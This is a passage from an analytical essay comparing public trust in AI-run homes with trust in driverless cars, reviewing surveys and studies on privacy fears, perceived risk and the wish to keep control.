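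Evidence on older people's homes also comes mostly from users. *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025) reports a University of Michigan poll of people aged 50 and over. Among those who had used AI-powered home security devices in the past year, 96% said the devices helped them live safely and independently at home, and 80% of voice assistant users said the same of voice assistants. In the same poll, 46% of older adults had very little or no trust in AI-generated information, which suggests that people can rely on AI devices at home and still doubt what AI tells them.

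Britons are more divided about machines that provide care. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that, of 3,513 UK residents surveyed in late 2024, 55% thought robotic care assistants would be beneficial and 58% were concerned about them. The institute described robots that work in places such as hospitals and nursing homes, so the answers are only a loose guide to views on care at home.

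Sensors that notice a fall or a missed meal are closer to what an AI-run home would do for an older person, but most studies of smart homes for this group are small. Direct Message News describes a 2026 study of 21 people aged 65 to 90 in Britain, Malta and Pakistan. They thought smart-home devices could help them stay independent, but named cost, privacy, trust and compatibility as obstacles. The study is far too small to measure how common these worries are.

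Homeowners' wishes for their devices suggest that many prefer to stay informed and in charge. In the OnePoll survey for Vivint, as Stacker reported, the top wishes were real-time alerts (38%), backup power (36%) and voice or app control from anywhere (33%). None of these requires the house to make decisions. However, Vivint sells home security, so the list of options may have reflected its products.

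Pew Research Center found in 2025 that nearly three-quarters of Americans would let AI help at least a little with daily tasks, although about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. That help could be anything from writing a shopping list to controlling the front door, so the three-quarters figure does not measure support for home automation.

### The claim that one in three would trust an AI-run home

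*House & Home*, a June 2025 post on the parenting blog Motherhood Moment, reported that 1 in 3 Americans would trust a home run entirely by AI. The post credited "a new report" but did not name the pollster or give the sample size.

Its figures on ownership, privacy and hacking match the survey that AHS had published a month earlier. AHS put the claim slightly more cautiously, as "nearly 1 in 3". It surveyed 1,006 homeowners and renters aged 18 to 75 in December 2024, half of them women. It did not publish the exact percentage, the wording of the question or the answer options.

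The missing wording matters because American polls on driverless cars have produced favourable shares from 7% to 45%, depending on the question, and polls on AI-run homes could vary just as much. "Run by AI" could also mean anything from dimming the lights to deciding who can come in.

AHS's sample probably makes the figure too high as well. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 36% of people with a smart speaker would trust an AI-run home and 20% of everyone else would. In AHS's sample, where 73% had a speaker, the overall result would be

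0.73 × 36% + 0.27 × 20% = 32%.

In Consumer Reports' sample, where 38% had one, it would be

0.38 × 36% + 0.62 × 20% = 26%.

The real correction could be larger or smaller, and there would be none if owners were no more trusting than other people.

About 82% of AHS respondents trusted their smart-home devices, but fewer than a third would trust AI to run the whole home, so more than half of those who trusted their devices would not have trusted AI with everything. Both answers come from the same skewed sample, so the gap of about 50 points is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

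Other industry surveys touch on the question indirectly. ASHB's *Smart Home Trends & Technology Adoption 2025* (2025), from a trade association for smart homes and buildings, reports that nearly 32% of respondents had AI functions at home, most often voice control. Of the respondents with these functions, 46%, or about 15% of the whole sample, had high trust in AI vendors to deliver responsible AI. People who trust a vendor may still not be willing to let its software run the house.

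LightNow's *AI Is Last on the List of Desired Smart Home Features* (2026) summarises a study in which homeowners cared far more about security, reliability and saving energy than about AI. This does not necessarily mean they distrust AI, since a person can want a lower heating bill without caring whether AI or a timer delivers it.

The evidence on cars is much stronger, because several pollsters have published their questions and some have repeated them for years. Outside a handful of academic studies, the main figure for AI-run homes comes from an AHS survey with no published wording, no known recruitment method and no earlier result to compare it with. Pew asked people how comfortable they would be in a driverless car, but about their homes it asked only which devices they had. A well-run poll on AI-run homes could plausibly find a share well above or below one in three.

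### What people fear at home

AHS found that 57% of its respondents were concerned about how companies collect and use their data, 46% feared hacking, and more than a third worried that devices would record them without permission. Among Americans in general, Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expect the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expect it to make their information more secure.

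The clearest evidence of how fears differ between devices comes from an earlier round of the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, published with The Alan Turing Institute as *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). The pollster drew 4,010 British adults at random from a panel in late 2022. About half of them judged each technology in the table below, ticking as many concerns as they liked from a list.

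| Concern | Smart speaker | Robot vacuum | Robotic care assistant | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will gather personal data that others could receive | 57% | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| It could physically hurt people | not on the list | 40% | 41% | 36% |
| It will be unreliable | 18% | 45% | 34% | 62% |
| It will be inaccurate, or less accurate than a person | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |

The wording of the second row varied by technology. Respondents could say that they might trip over the vacuum, that the care assistant could hurt someone, or that driverless cars would cause more accidents than human drivers.

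In broad terms, people worry about privacy in AI-run homes and about safety in driverless cars. Among people already concerned about smart speakers, the most common fear was that others would receive their information (79%). Data was the least common of the listed concerns about driverless cars. People worried far more that the car would not always work, which was also the main worry of American drivers.

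With the other two devices, however, people worried more about physical harm (tripping over a robot vacuum or being injured by a care robot) than about the devices' data. Both machines move around, as cars do. People fear being watched mostly by devices that listen or film, and this fear dominates surveys about the home because the speaker is the most common device there. The survey's design also accounts for some of the contrast, since respondents had no chance to say that a smart speaker might hurt someone. A home in which AI controlled the boiler and the locks as well as the microphones could easily raise fears of both injury and being watched.

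In the 2024 round, 69% thought driverless cars would be unreliable and 59% thought care robots would be unsafe. Both shares had risen since the first round, but the comparison is not exact because that round left out Northern Ireland. The institute dropped smart speakers and robot vacuums from the second round and has no newer figures for them.

Haney and colleagues found a similar contrast between devices that listen and devices that do not, though it was weaker when they asked directly about worry. The share of owners with at least some concern about privacy ranged from 54% for security devices to 73% for voice assistants, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. But only 37% of voice assistant owners thought they could protect their privacy while using the device, compared with more than half of respondents for every other kind of device.

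There is little evidence about particular rooms, and Haney and colleagues reported no separate results for bedrooms, bathrooms or living rooms. Keeping a device out of private areas of the home was one of the four most common precautions in their survey. Thermostat owners took this precaution less often than owners of security devices or voice assistants, and they were less careful than any other group of owners about what they said or did near the device.

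The ways in which companies or criminals might misuse data made surprisingly little difference. Haney and colleagues described ten such scenarios, and between 60% and 71% of people were at least somewhat concerned about each. Four drew the strongest reactions, with about 46% moderately or extremely concerned:

- having to give more personal information than they were comfortable with
- tracking that violates people's rights
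- combining data to reveal private things about members of the household
- tracking that leads to physical harm

In the last of these, the harm comes from being watched. For example, a stalker could use a smart lock's records to learn when someone is home alone.

AHS found that 46% of device owners had experienced Wi-Fi or internet trouble, 33% had lost their system in a power cut and 20% had devices fail because a battery died. These failures are mostly a nuisance, but they would matter more in a house that relied on software to open the door or keep the heating on.

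Devices can also stop working because the manufacturer ends support for them. LightNow gives the example of Google, which ended support and remote control for older Nest thermostats that still worked. Consumer Reports found that about 42% of people with smart devices, including smartphones, had at least one that had lost software support. Of those people, 40% first found out when the device stopped working, and 39% got a notice from the manufacturer. Afterwards, 36% replaced the device with a new smart one, 5% went back to an ordinary one, and 35% kept using it as before, without the security updates that help keep hackers out.

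## Studies that compare trust in cars with trust in homes

Separate polls about driverless cars and smart homes cannot show which of the two people trust more, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. It would be fairer to ask the same people about both technologies on the same scale, but few researchers have done so. Biały and colleagues found that attitudes to AI depend heavily on the field of use, and they note that few reviews have compared fields.

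In the most direct comparison, published in 2019, a research team described a driverless car and a smart home to 129 people in western Germany. The participants trusted the home clearly more than the car, though on average they trusted neither.

### One survey with two scenarios

The team first ran focus groups to find scenarios that people could picture themselves in. Everyone who took the online questionnaire then read about both technologies. The car was at the highest level of automation and needed no human input, and its description mentioned details such as stopping at traffic lights and recognising traffic jams. The home's description included an electronic door lock and camera surveillance. Each description came with a sketch.

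Participants rated how much they trusted each system and whether they intended to use it, on scales from 1 to 6. The team counted an average above the midpoint of 3.5 as acceptance and an average below it as rejection. Average trust was below 3.5 for both systems.

To compare them, the team used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a test that sets each person's rating of the home against the same person's rating of the car. The result was F = 49.06, with 1 and 128 degrees of freedom, which chance would almost never produce. The effect size, called partial eta-squared, follows from those numbers:

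49.06 / (49.06 + 128) = 0.277

This figure excludes differences in how trusting people are overall and covers only the variation between each person's two ratings. About 28% of that variation comes from the group's average lead for the home, and the other 72% comes from differences between people in the size and direction of their own gaps. By the usual rule of thumb, a value above 0.14 (14%) is a large effect.

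Partial eta-squared does not give the size of the gap in points on the scale, but the same numbers show how consistent the gap was across participants. The average gap was √(49.06 / 129), or 0.62, standard deviations of the individual gaps. If those gaps followed a bell curve, about 73% of participants trusted the home more and about 27% trusted the car more.

People's intentions differed much less. The intention to use the home was slightly higher than the intention to use the car, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that participants were willing to use both. For the car, that verdict is fragile. The average was 3.96 among the 39 men and 3.31 among the 90 women, which gives an overall figure of

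(39 × 3.96 + 90 × 3.31) / 129 = 3.51.

Participants' average score for using a driverless car was on the willing side of the scale by 0.01 points. With equal numbers of men and women, the average would have been 3.64.

When participants had to choose one, 83 (64.3%) preferred a home with smart applications and 46 (35.7%) preferred an autonomous car. A split that uneven would rarely arise by chance in a group of 129. People can have similar intentions toward both and still split this way, because someone who rates the home 4.2 and the car 4.0 is nearly indifferent but still has to pick one. The choice also reflects more than trust, since a person might pick the smart home because they live in a city and have no use for a car.

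The team also asked what would persuade people to use each system. For the car, the strongest incentive was a ride in a test environment (4.33), followed by environmental benefit (4.01) and getting the car for free (3.96). For the home, it was energy efficiency (4.20), followed by getting the home for free (3.88) and lower costs (3.73), while a visit to a show house came fourth (3.55). Trust in the manufacturer scored below the midpoint for both, at 3.30 for the car and 3.34 for the home.

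### Who trusted which

Men trusted both systems more than women did. Gender accounted for 6.7% of the variation in trust in the car and 4.7% for the home. Both effects are small compared with the difference between the two technologies, and they are too close together to show that gender matters more for cars. However, women were clearly less willing than men to use the car.

Technical affinity, meaning interest and confidence in technology, showed a similar pattern. The team split the sample into a less technical half, which averaged 3.15 out of 6 for affinity, and a more technical half, which averaged 5.13. The more technical half trusted both systems more, with an effect of 6.0% for the home and 4.2% for the car. Technical affinity correlated with trust in the home at 0.265 and with trust in the car at 0.230.

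People who guarded their privacy more in general trusted the smart home less (a correlation of −0.283) and were less inclined to use it (−0.251). The team reported no such link for the car. It then split the sample into a more private and a less private half, found no statistically significant difference between them, and concluded that privacy made no significant difference. That conclusion is probably too cautious, because the split treats a person just above the cut the same as someone at the very top of the scale, and the test for trust only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060, where the limit was 0.05). The correlations use everyone's full score and suggest a modest effect, with privacy and trust in the home sharing about 8% of their variation.

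How readily people trusted others made no difference to either rating.

### How far the German result can carry

The team used a convenience sample, recruited mostly through social media. The average age was about 30, 70% were women and nearly everyone had a driving licence. This mix could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two ratings. Young people are the most enthusiastic about driverless cars in American polls, so an older sample might have shown a wider gap.

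The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The researchers list driving as the first scenario and the home as the second, and they don't mention randomizing the order. If everyone read about a driverless car first, the smart home may have seemed less risky by comparison.

The two descriptions also differed in how much control people gave up. The car did everything, whereas the researchers' definition of a smart home also covered residents who check a camera and then open the front door themselves. Participants may have been comparing a fully automated car with a home they mostly control remotely.

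The researchers suggest that people feel attached to technology they use in their own home and not in public, which may make it easier to trust. The survey did not test this idea. A simpler explanation is that a mistake by the car could kill the person using it.

### Where trust matters most

In his 2019 dissertation, Vetter fitted the same model to three separate surveys rather than asking one group of people to rate several technologies. Two of the surveys were about systems used in the home. One covered voice assistants, and the other covered a system that shifts some of a household's electricity use to other times without waiting for a command. The third survey was about autonomous driving.

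The model's path coefficients show how strongly trust and other beliefs are related to people's attitudes and plans for each system, but the model does not show which system people trusted most.

| Link in the model | Voice assistants | Control of household power use | Autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| From trust in the system to attitude | 0.142 | 0.094 | 0.359 |
| From perceived advantages to intention to use | 0.385 | 0.128 | 0.089 |

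If two people differ by two standard deviations in trust but match on the other beliefs in the model, their predicted attitudes to voice assistants differ by 0.28 standard deviations (2 × 0.142). The predicted difference is 0.19 for control of household power and 0.72 for autonomous driving.

The order is reversed for perceived advantages. If two people differed by the same amount in how useful they found each technology, their intentions to use it would differ by 0.77 standard deviations for a voice assistant, 0.26 for household power and 0.18 for autonomous driving. People who find a voice assistant useful will probably plan to use one, but people may find an autonomous car useful and still not plan to ride in one.

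The results for trust separate the car from both home systems. For advantages, the household power system (0.128) is much closer to the car than to the other home system, the voice assistant. Voice assistants were already on sale when Vetter wrote, while most people could only imagine the other two systems. Familiarity may explain the results for advantages better than the difference between home and road.

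The coefficient of 0.089 for autonomous driving measures only the direct effect of the cars' advantages on intention. Advantages can also raise intention indirectly, by improving attitude, so the small coefficient does not show that people ignore them.

The coefficients from the three surveys are hard to compare because different people answered each one, and a younger or more technical group in one survey could change the result. Standardised coefficients also depend on how much answers vary within a survey. If nearly everyone trusts voice assistants to about the same degree, trust cannot explain much of the difference in their attitudes, however much it matters to each person. The gap between 0.359 and the two home figures is wide enough that it probably reflects something real about driving, but the gap between 0.142 and 0.094 is too small to interpret.

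Vetter's dissertation does not establish for which of the three systems trust in the manufacturer matters most, because his written summary contradicts his tables.

### How people weigh risk against benefit

If trust matters more where people could get hurt, it makes sense to measure perceived risk and benefit directly. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) did this for 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Its 1,100 participants represented the German population by age, gender and education, a far better sample than the 129-person survey had.

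Each person judged a random 15 of the statements, so about 230 people rated each one. They rated how likely each statement was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they saw it as positive or negative overall, which the researchers call its value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%. A risk of 0% is neutral, and +100% would mean that everyone gave the riskiest possible answer. The percentages are positions on this scale, not shares of people.

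Self-driving cars were the most expected of all 71 statements, at +68.9%. People rated their risk at +36.1%, close to the +34.7% average for all statements, and their benefit at +22.3%, the eighth highest. Germans rated their overall value at +3.6%, which is neutral because about 230 answers that vary this widely have a margin of error of around seven points. That rating still ranked thirteenth of 71 because the list included many grim possibilities, such as AI determining warfare and AI deciding about our death.

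The researchers then worked out how risk and benefit combine. With both written as decimals, so that +36.1% becomes 0.361, their equation is

value = 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit.

For self-driving cars, risk lowers the predicted value by 0.177 and benefit raises it by 0.150. The other two terms together add 0.023, and neither of their coefficients (0.012 and 0.138) differs reliably from zero. The prediction is about −0.4%, and the actual value is +3.6%. People like self-driving cars slightly more than predicted, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

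The list contains no statement about cleaning, cooking, heating, locks or any other household job. The closest items are a helper with personal tasks and a conversation partner in elderly care. Another item, AI that supervises people's private lives, is close to what some people fear from cameras and microphones at home.

| In ten years, AI ... | Risk | Benefit | Value | Value from the equation |
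|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 36% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| takes off, flies and lands aeroplanes | 37% | 14% | −7% | −7% |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 2% | 29% | 18% | 20% |
| is a conversation partner in elderly care | −6% | 26% | 18% | 21% |
| supervises our private life | 67% | −28% | −51% | −53% |

The equation predicts that the helper will score about 20 points higher than the car. The difference in risk accounts for 17 of those points and the difference in benefit for 5, while the interaction term subtracts one. People found the two almost equally useful but liked the helper more because it seemed nearly harmless.

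An AI-run home could resemble either the helper or the supervisor of private life, which are 68 points apart in value, with the car in between. A German comparing an AI-run home with a driverless car might therefore prefer the home if they think first of the heating, or the car if they think first of the cameras.

Ratings of risk and benefit together explain 96.5% of the variation in ratings of value, but this figure describes the averages for 71 statements. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the noise in individual answers, so predicting what one person thinks of a self-driving car would be much harder. People also gave the three ratings one after another for the same statement, so a general feeling of like or dislike could have influenced all of them. Statements that people found riskier did tend to seem less useful to them (a correlation of −0.524), even though a dangerous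 machine can still be useful.

### Polls that put driving beside household tasks

American polls make a cruder comparison by asking people which jobs on a list they would give to a machine. The poll that found the widest gap between driving and housework was run by Study.com, an online education company, which asked 1,031 US adults about AI-powered robots. Digital Trends reported the results in *Survey says*.

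| Task | Would let a robot do it |
|---|---|
| Clean the house | 73% |
| Landscape the yard | 64% |
| Service their car | 54% |
| Cook | 50% |
| Choose their clothes | 38% |
| Teach their child | 33% |
| Drive their car | 29% |
| Perform surgery | 23% |
| Cut their hair | 20% |
| Drive their children to school | 14% |

In a Study.com survey, two and a half times as many people said they would let a robot clean their house as said they would let one drive their car. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, so the gap is probably more reliable than the individual percentages. Robot vacuums have been on sale for years, so some respondents were probably thinking of one they already owned.

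Brookings, a research institute in Washington, found much less enthusiasm for household robots when it asked people which kinds they would be interested in. In its survey, 20% chose a robot that helps to clean the house, 17% one that provides home security and 9% one that helps to care for a child or an ageing relative. The word "interested" probably explains much of the difference from Study.com's 73%, since people can be happy for a robot to clean without wanting to get one.

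*Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (CBS News, 2026) reports how comfortable 2,500 US adults were in March 2026 with AI doing various jobs. People were comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring jobs, such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI driving their taxis, making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or handling their finances. Age made only a slight difference. The analysis mentions no household tasks, so it doesn't show where the home would rank, but driving ranks alongside other jobs in which a mistake is expensive or dangerous. People who did not want AI to drive their taxi or manage their money were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis, which suggests that some of the reluctance is a general view of AI and has little to do with cars.

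### The home or the stakes?

All of these comparisons share a weakness. They set a task that can kill the passenger against functions that mostly provide comfort. If people trust the smart home more, the reason might be that it is their home, or that little can go wrong in it. In the German survey of 129 people, the home also left more decisions to its residents. The survey measured a single gap, and at least three differences could have produced it:

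gap = effect of the place + effect of the stakes + effect of control

One measurement cannot separate three unknowns, so researchers need to look for cases in which the place stays the same and the stakes change, or the reverse.

Study.com's list happens to include some comparisons within a single domain. In the home, acceptance falls from 73% for cleaning to 33% for teaching a child. Among jobs that involve a car, it falls from 54% for servicing it to 14% for driving children to school. Each drop is 40 points, about as large as the 44-point gap between cleaning the house and driving the car. The most useful comparison is between driving the car (29%) and driving children to school (14%), since the machine and the road are the same and only the passengers differ. The stakes may not be the only difference, though, because children on their own have no adult in the car to step in.

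The stakes do not explain every answer on the list. Only 20% would let a robot cut their hair or plan their wedding, although a mistake in either is unlikely to kill anyone. People seem to keep some jobs for humans because they are personal. Nearly twice as many people would accept a robot mechanic as a robot driver, even though badly repaired brakes could also kill someone. People may be reacting to how vividly they can imagine the accident as well as to how bad it would be.

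In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens about tasks that AI would do without human review or oversight. Of these, 57% said they definitely would not let it drive them and their family on the highway. Among parents of children under 18, 60% definitely would not let it watch or supervise their child when they could not. Supervising a child usually happens at home, and parents refused it about as often as the full sample refused highway driving. The three-point difference is too small to be meaningful, because the parents are a smaller group with a larger margin of error.

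In the same survey, no more than 28% of Americans were willing to let AI do any one of the general tasks listed. The tasks that reached 28% were fairly mild: negotiating the price of a major purchase and answering their calls and messages. Removing all human oversight seems to put people off almost regardless of the task, so control may account for part of the German gap too.

In an older American survey, Pew Research Center (2017) also found that nearly six in ten would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. A similar share would not want to use a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member. The caregiver would often work in the home, and its failures could injure someone frail. Acceptance of AI is also low for serious decisions unrelated to cars or homes. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one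 American in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

The closest thing to a controlled check is another German study, *Understanding Trust in Automation* (Biermann, Otten and Ziefle, 2023). Its 90 participants read two scenarios in random order, one about a self-driving shuttle service and the other about a home video system that recognises movements and detects falls. The home system is an assisted-living technology for people who might otherwise need more care, and its failures could be serious, since someone whose fall is missed could lie on the floor for hours.

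The home system no longer had the higher average, with trust at 4.66 out of 6 for the fall detector and 4.81 for the shuttle, on a scale that started at 1. The study reports no significance test, and with 90 people a difference of 0.15 could easily be due to chance, unless people who rated one system highly nearly always rated the other highly too. The two are best treated as tied. If being at home were enough to make people trust a system, the fall detector should have scored higher.

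The check is only partial. The fall detector uses a camera, and cameras in private rooms put people off however reliable they are, so worry about privacy might have cancelled out a real advantage for the home. The sample also differed, with more men than women and 61% university graduates, and the vehicle was a shared shuttle rather than a private car.

The questions are a bigger problem. Both averages are far above the 3.5 that neither system reached in the 129-person survey, and German opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in four years. One of the statements that participants rated in 2023 was "I would only use this technology if I felt I could trust it". A person who deeply distrusts driverless shuttles could agree with that. If the other statements were similar, the scale partly measured how much trust matters to people and not how much of it they had. That would fit one of the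 study's odder results, that people who agreed more strongly that distrust comes from disappointment and bad experience also scored higher on trust in the shuttle, with a correlation of 0.474.

A survey could separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the stakes by varying both. It could ask the same people about a car that parks itself in an empty car park, a robotaxi on a motorway, a home that adjusts its own lights and a home in which AI runs the gas boiler, with each system described as acting without permission. If people trust AI more because it is in a home, they should trust the lights more than the parking car and the boiler more than the robotaxi. If trust depends on the stakes, they should trust the boiler about as little as the robotaxi and the parking car about as much as the lights.

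## How much control people want to keep

The 129 people in the German survey may have trusted the smart home more partly because it left them more control than the driverless car did. In surveys, drivers prefer cars that assist them to cars that drive themselves, and most fear losing control. The evidence on homes is more limited, but thermostat records suggest that people usually leave an automatic system alone when they can override it.

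### Why being able to intervene might matter

Suppose a passenger is deciding whether to get into a self-driving car. The risk she expects depends on how often she thinks the car makes a dangerous mistake and on how many of those mistakes she thinks she could stop:

expected risk = m × (1 − c)

A rider's expected risk is m(1 − c), where m is the chance of a dangerous mistake on one trip and c is the share of mistakes she believes she would catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she puts m at 1 in 10,000. In a car without controls, c is zero, so her expected risk is 1 in 10,000. If the car has a brake pedal and she thinks she would catch nine mistakes in ten, her expected risk is 1 in 100,000. If the most she will accept is 1 in 50,000, she will ride only in the car with the pedal, even though she rates the software in both cars equally.

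The pedal lowers the amount of trust she needs. Vetter similarly reasons in his dissertation that people who feel in charge of a situation have less need to trust anyone else in it. He also makes a separate prediction that having control will make people trust the car and its manufacturer more.

For *I'm curious, I'm open to it, I test it, I trust it!*, Zoellick, Kluy and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with 21 staff and students of a Berlin university hospital that was about to introduce driverless buses. Some participants said that more control would help them trust the bus. Much of the theory, by contrast, treats control and trust as opposites, because nobody needs to trust a thing they fully control. The researchers suggest that people may use "trust" in everyday speech to mean feeling comfortable. If so, a survey could record more trust in a car with a steering wheel even though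 its passengers depend on the software less.

"Perceived control" is ambiguous too. It can mean the feeling of being able to overrule a system, but some researchers use it to mean a person's confidence that they could manage to use an automated car. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* defines perceived behavioural control this way. Someone who finds it easy to hail a robotaxi could score high on that measure without being able to steer the car.

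### Cars that help and cars that drive

For *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Cars*, Strobel and Dana (2021) surveyed 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Most respondents expressed high or very high acceptance of systems that automate part of the driving, but acceptance was significantly lower for full automation. *eHMI*, a review of how automated vehicles communicate with people, cites a survey of more than 600 US drivers in which many would accept partial automation but only 15.5% would be satisfied with a fully autonomous car.

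Neither sample is good enough to give a reliable percentage for a whole country. The direction of the result is more reliable because it matches the AAA Foundation's finding that drivers' preferences drifted over several years towards cars that still need a driver.

AAA also asks drivers what carmakers should work on. The Star's *Could improving vehicle safety technology pave the way for self-driving cars* (2021) reports that 80% wanted better versions of current safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, and 22% wanted manufacturers to focus on self-driving cars. Those figures add up to 102%, so drivers could choose both. Puma reports that 78% still favoured safety systems in January 2025, but the share who gave priority to self-driving had fallen to 18% in 2022 and 13% by January 2025. More drivers, 24%, gave priority to new vehicle styles.

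Drivers may prefer safety systems for reasons other than keeping control. They can buy a car with emergency braking now, and they know what it is for. Emergency braking also takes control from the driver for a moment, since it brakes on its own. In the 2025 poll, 64% of drivers definitely or probably wanted it in their next car, and 59% wanted lane keeping. Many drivers seem happy to let a car take over briefly to prevent a crash, as long as they do the rest of the driving.

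When YouGov asked Americans more directly about giving up oversight, 57% said they definitely would not let AI drive their family on the highway unsupervised, the same share that ruled out letting it choose military targets and fire weapons. More (65%) ruled out letting it fly a passenger plane they were on, and 55%, slightly fewer than for driving, ruled out letting it represent them in a legal dispute or decide whether they got a job.

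YouGov did not ask about the same tasks with a human supervising, so its figures don't measure how much supervision would increase acceptance. In the Rutgers University survey, fewer than 10% of Americans would let AI make the final hiring decision, but 34% would accept it as an assistant. That means at least 24% would accept AI in hiring only if a person stayed in charge. But between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all in decisions such as hiring, loans and parole.

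The supervisor could also be somebody else. In one of the Berlin focus groups, a man pointed out that airline passengers cannot tell whether anybody is in the cockpit or whether the autopilot is flying while the pilot drinks coffee. A woman answered that she knew someone was there who could step in, and that was enough for her even though she had no control over the plane. YouGov's wording leaves open whether "human oversight" means a parent behind the wheel or an employee watching from a control room, and people may feel differently about the two.

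### What drivers fear losing

Vetter's survey on autonomous driving gives the most detailed picture of what control means to people. He ran it online in Germany in March 2016 and analysed 242 responses, more than half of them from people in their twenties. He measured perceived control with three statements about losing control, so people who disagreed counted as feeling more in control.

| Statement | Agreed partly or fully | Correlation between disagreeing and intending to use an autonomous car |
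|---|---|---|
| I am afraid of losing control over the autonomous vehicle | 71.4% | 0.47 |
| Autonomous vehicles patronise the people in them | 60.8% | 0.51 |
| Autonomous driving means losing my freedom | 49.4% | 0.57 |

Fear of losing control was the most common complaint, but loss of freedom correlated most strongly with whether people intended to use the car. The three correlations are too similar to rank with confidence, though they suggest that accident risk is only part of why people want control. Someone might believe the car would never crash and still resent being driven. In the same survey, 78% agreed that autonomous driving would take the fun out of driving, and that objection carried more weight than any other disadvantage, including cost and data protection.

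Perceived control also predicted trust, as Vetter expected. In his model, only one arrow leads to trust in the manufacturer, and it comes from perceived control, which explains 10.1% of the variation. With a single arrow, the path coefficient is the square root of that share:

√0.101 = 0.32

In the path model, perceived control and trust in the manufacturer both predict trust in the car. Vetter's published correlations imply a path coefficient of about 0.40 for perceived control.

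A single survey cannot show that control comes first, since people who think the software is bad will also be afraid to hand control to it. An experiment offers better evidence. UM-Dearborn's *How we'll ultimately learn to trust autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes one in which the psychologists Marie Waung and Pam McAuslan gave people different short texts about autonomous vehicles. Some emphasised research, regulation and vehicle standards, while others emphasised how quickly manufacturers could get the cars to market. The researchers also varied how much control people would have over the vehicle.

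Trust was lowest among people who read about speed to market and expected little control. Expecting more control offset their worries about a rushed launch. That fits the idea that control matters most when people doubt the car, since in the formula above the brake pedal has a larger effect when m is larger. But the participants only read about the cars and never used the control they were promised.

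Vetter's respondents objected much less to other people giving up control than to giving it up themselves. While 76% accepted others using autonomous cars, 63% said they would not use one themselves as soon as it was available. Strobel and Dana found a smaller difference. For about half of the systems they asked about, people were not significantly more or less accepting of their own use than of use by others. The questions in the two studies differed, however, and it is easier to tolerate other people using a system than to want them to use it.

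### A simulated home that overrules its resident

Few researchers have tested how much control people want to keep at home. For *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023), Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues built a 3D living room that people could move around in a web browser. Participants used a virtual phone to do simple tasks, such as switching on the lamp or the television, while the house behaved in one of four ways. The researchers also varied how often the house acted or sent messages and how often it went against what the resident wanted.

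In one scenario, the resident comes home on a summer afternoon and turns on the lights. The house turns them off to save energy. The resident tries again, and the house keeps them off. The researchers call this an interaction conflict. High-conflict scenarios contained more than three of these conflicts, while low-conflict scenarios had one mild conflict or none.

Halvachi and colleagues received 324 responses and excluded those that looked careless or false, which left 128. The averages below use the study's own scales, where higher numbers mean more trust or acceptance.

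| What the house does | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Only carries out commands | 6.71 | 3.93 |
| Gives information or suggestions | 5.12 | 3.75 |
| Proposes an action and waits for a "yes" | 6.35 | 4.43 |
| Acts without asking or telling | 5.83 | 3.89 |

When the house's actions conflicted little with what participants wanted, they trusted a house that acted without asking about as much as one that only obeyed. When there was a lot of conflict, they trusted it significantly less than the obedient house. Trust in the house that asked first was in between and did not differ significantly from either. People seem to mind losing control mainly when the house does something they don't want.

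People put the least trust in the house that only gave information or suggestions, whether there was much conflict or little. This is harder to explain, because that house left every decision to the resident. It may have annoyed people, since one version showed a warning about energy use every 30 seconds. But that is only a guess, because the study found no significant effect of frequency on trust (p = 0.19), although its abstract reports one.

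People accepted the house that asked first more than the others, but the differences in acceptance between the four houses were only just significant (p = 0.04). The acceptance score also included statements about control, such as whether the system left the resident enough control, which would favour any house that asked permission. This cannot fully explain the result, because the obedient house left people even more control and scored lower.

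The experiment was small for its design. It combined four types of house, two frequencies and two degrees of conflict, which left an average of eight people in each of the 16 combinations. The participants were 26 years old on average, 84% were men, and most rated themselves as experienced with computers. None of them had to live in the house afterwards.

### When households overrule the thermostat

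Thermostats provide evidence from real homes. On hot afternoons, when demand for electricity is high, some North American utilities raise the thermostat settings of households that have signed up, so that their air conditioning runs less. Residents who get too hot can override the change.

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covered 6,389 thermostats in the summer of 2019 and found an overall override rate of 12.9%. A typical event started at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), a report from NRECA, the association of US rural electricity cooperatives, found that participants in a pilot programme opted out at a rate of 13% in summer events and 6% in winter ones. In both cases, people usually let an outside company adjust the temperature of their home.

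These households had agreed to take part, though, and they are a minority. *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*, by the market-research company Parks Associates, reports that about 20% of US smart-thermostat households are in such programmes. People who hate the idea of a utility adjusting their thermostat don't sign up, so they don't appear in the override data.

In August 2017, Vetter asked Germans how they would feel about letting an energy supplier switch their household appliances on and off remotely, and he analysed 350 responses. About 55% leaned towards agreeing that this would mean a loss of control. In his model, loss of control had more weight than any of the other six drawbacks he listed, including fire and spoiled food. Although 56% strongly expected the supplier to use their data for other purposes, that expectation had almost no weight, possibly because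 people assume that companies will use their data whatever they buy.

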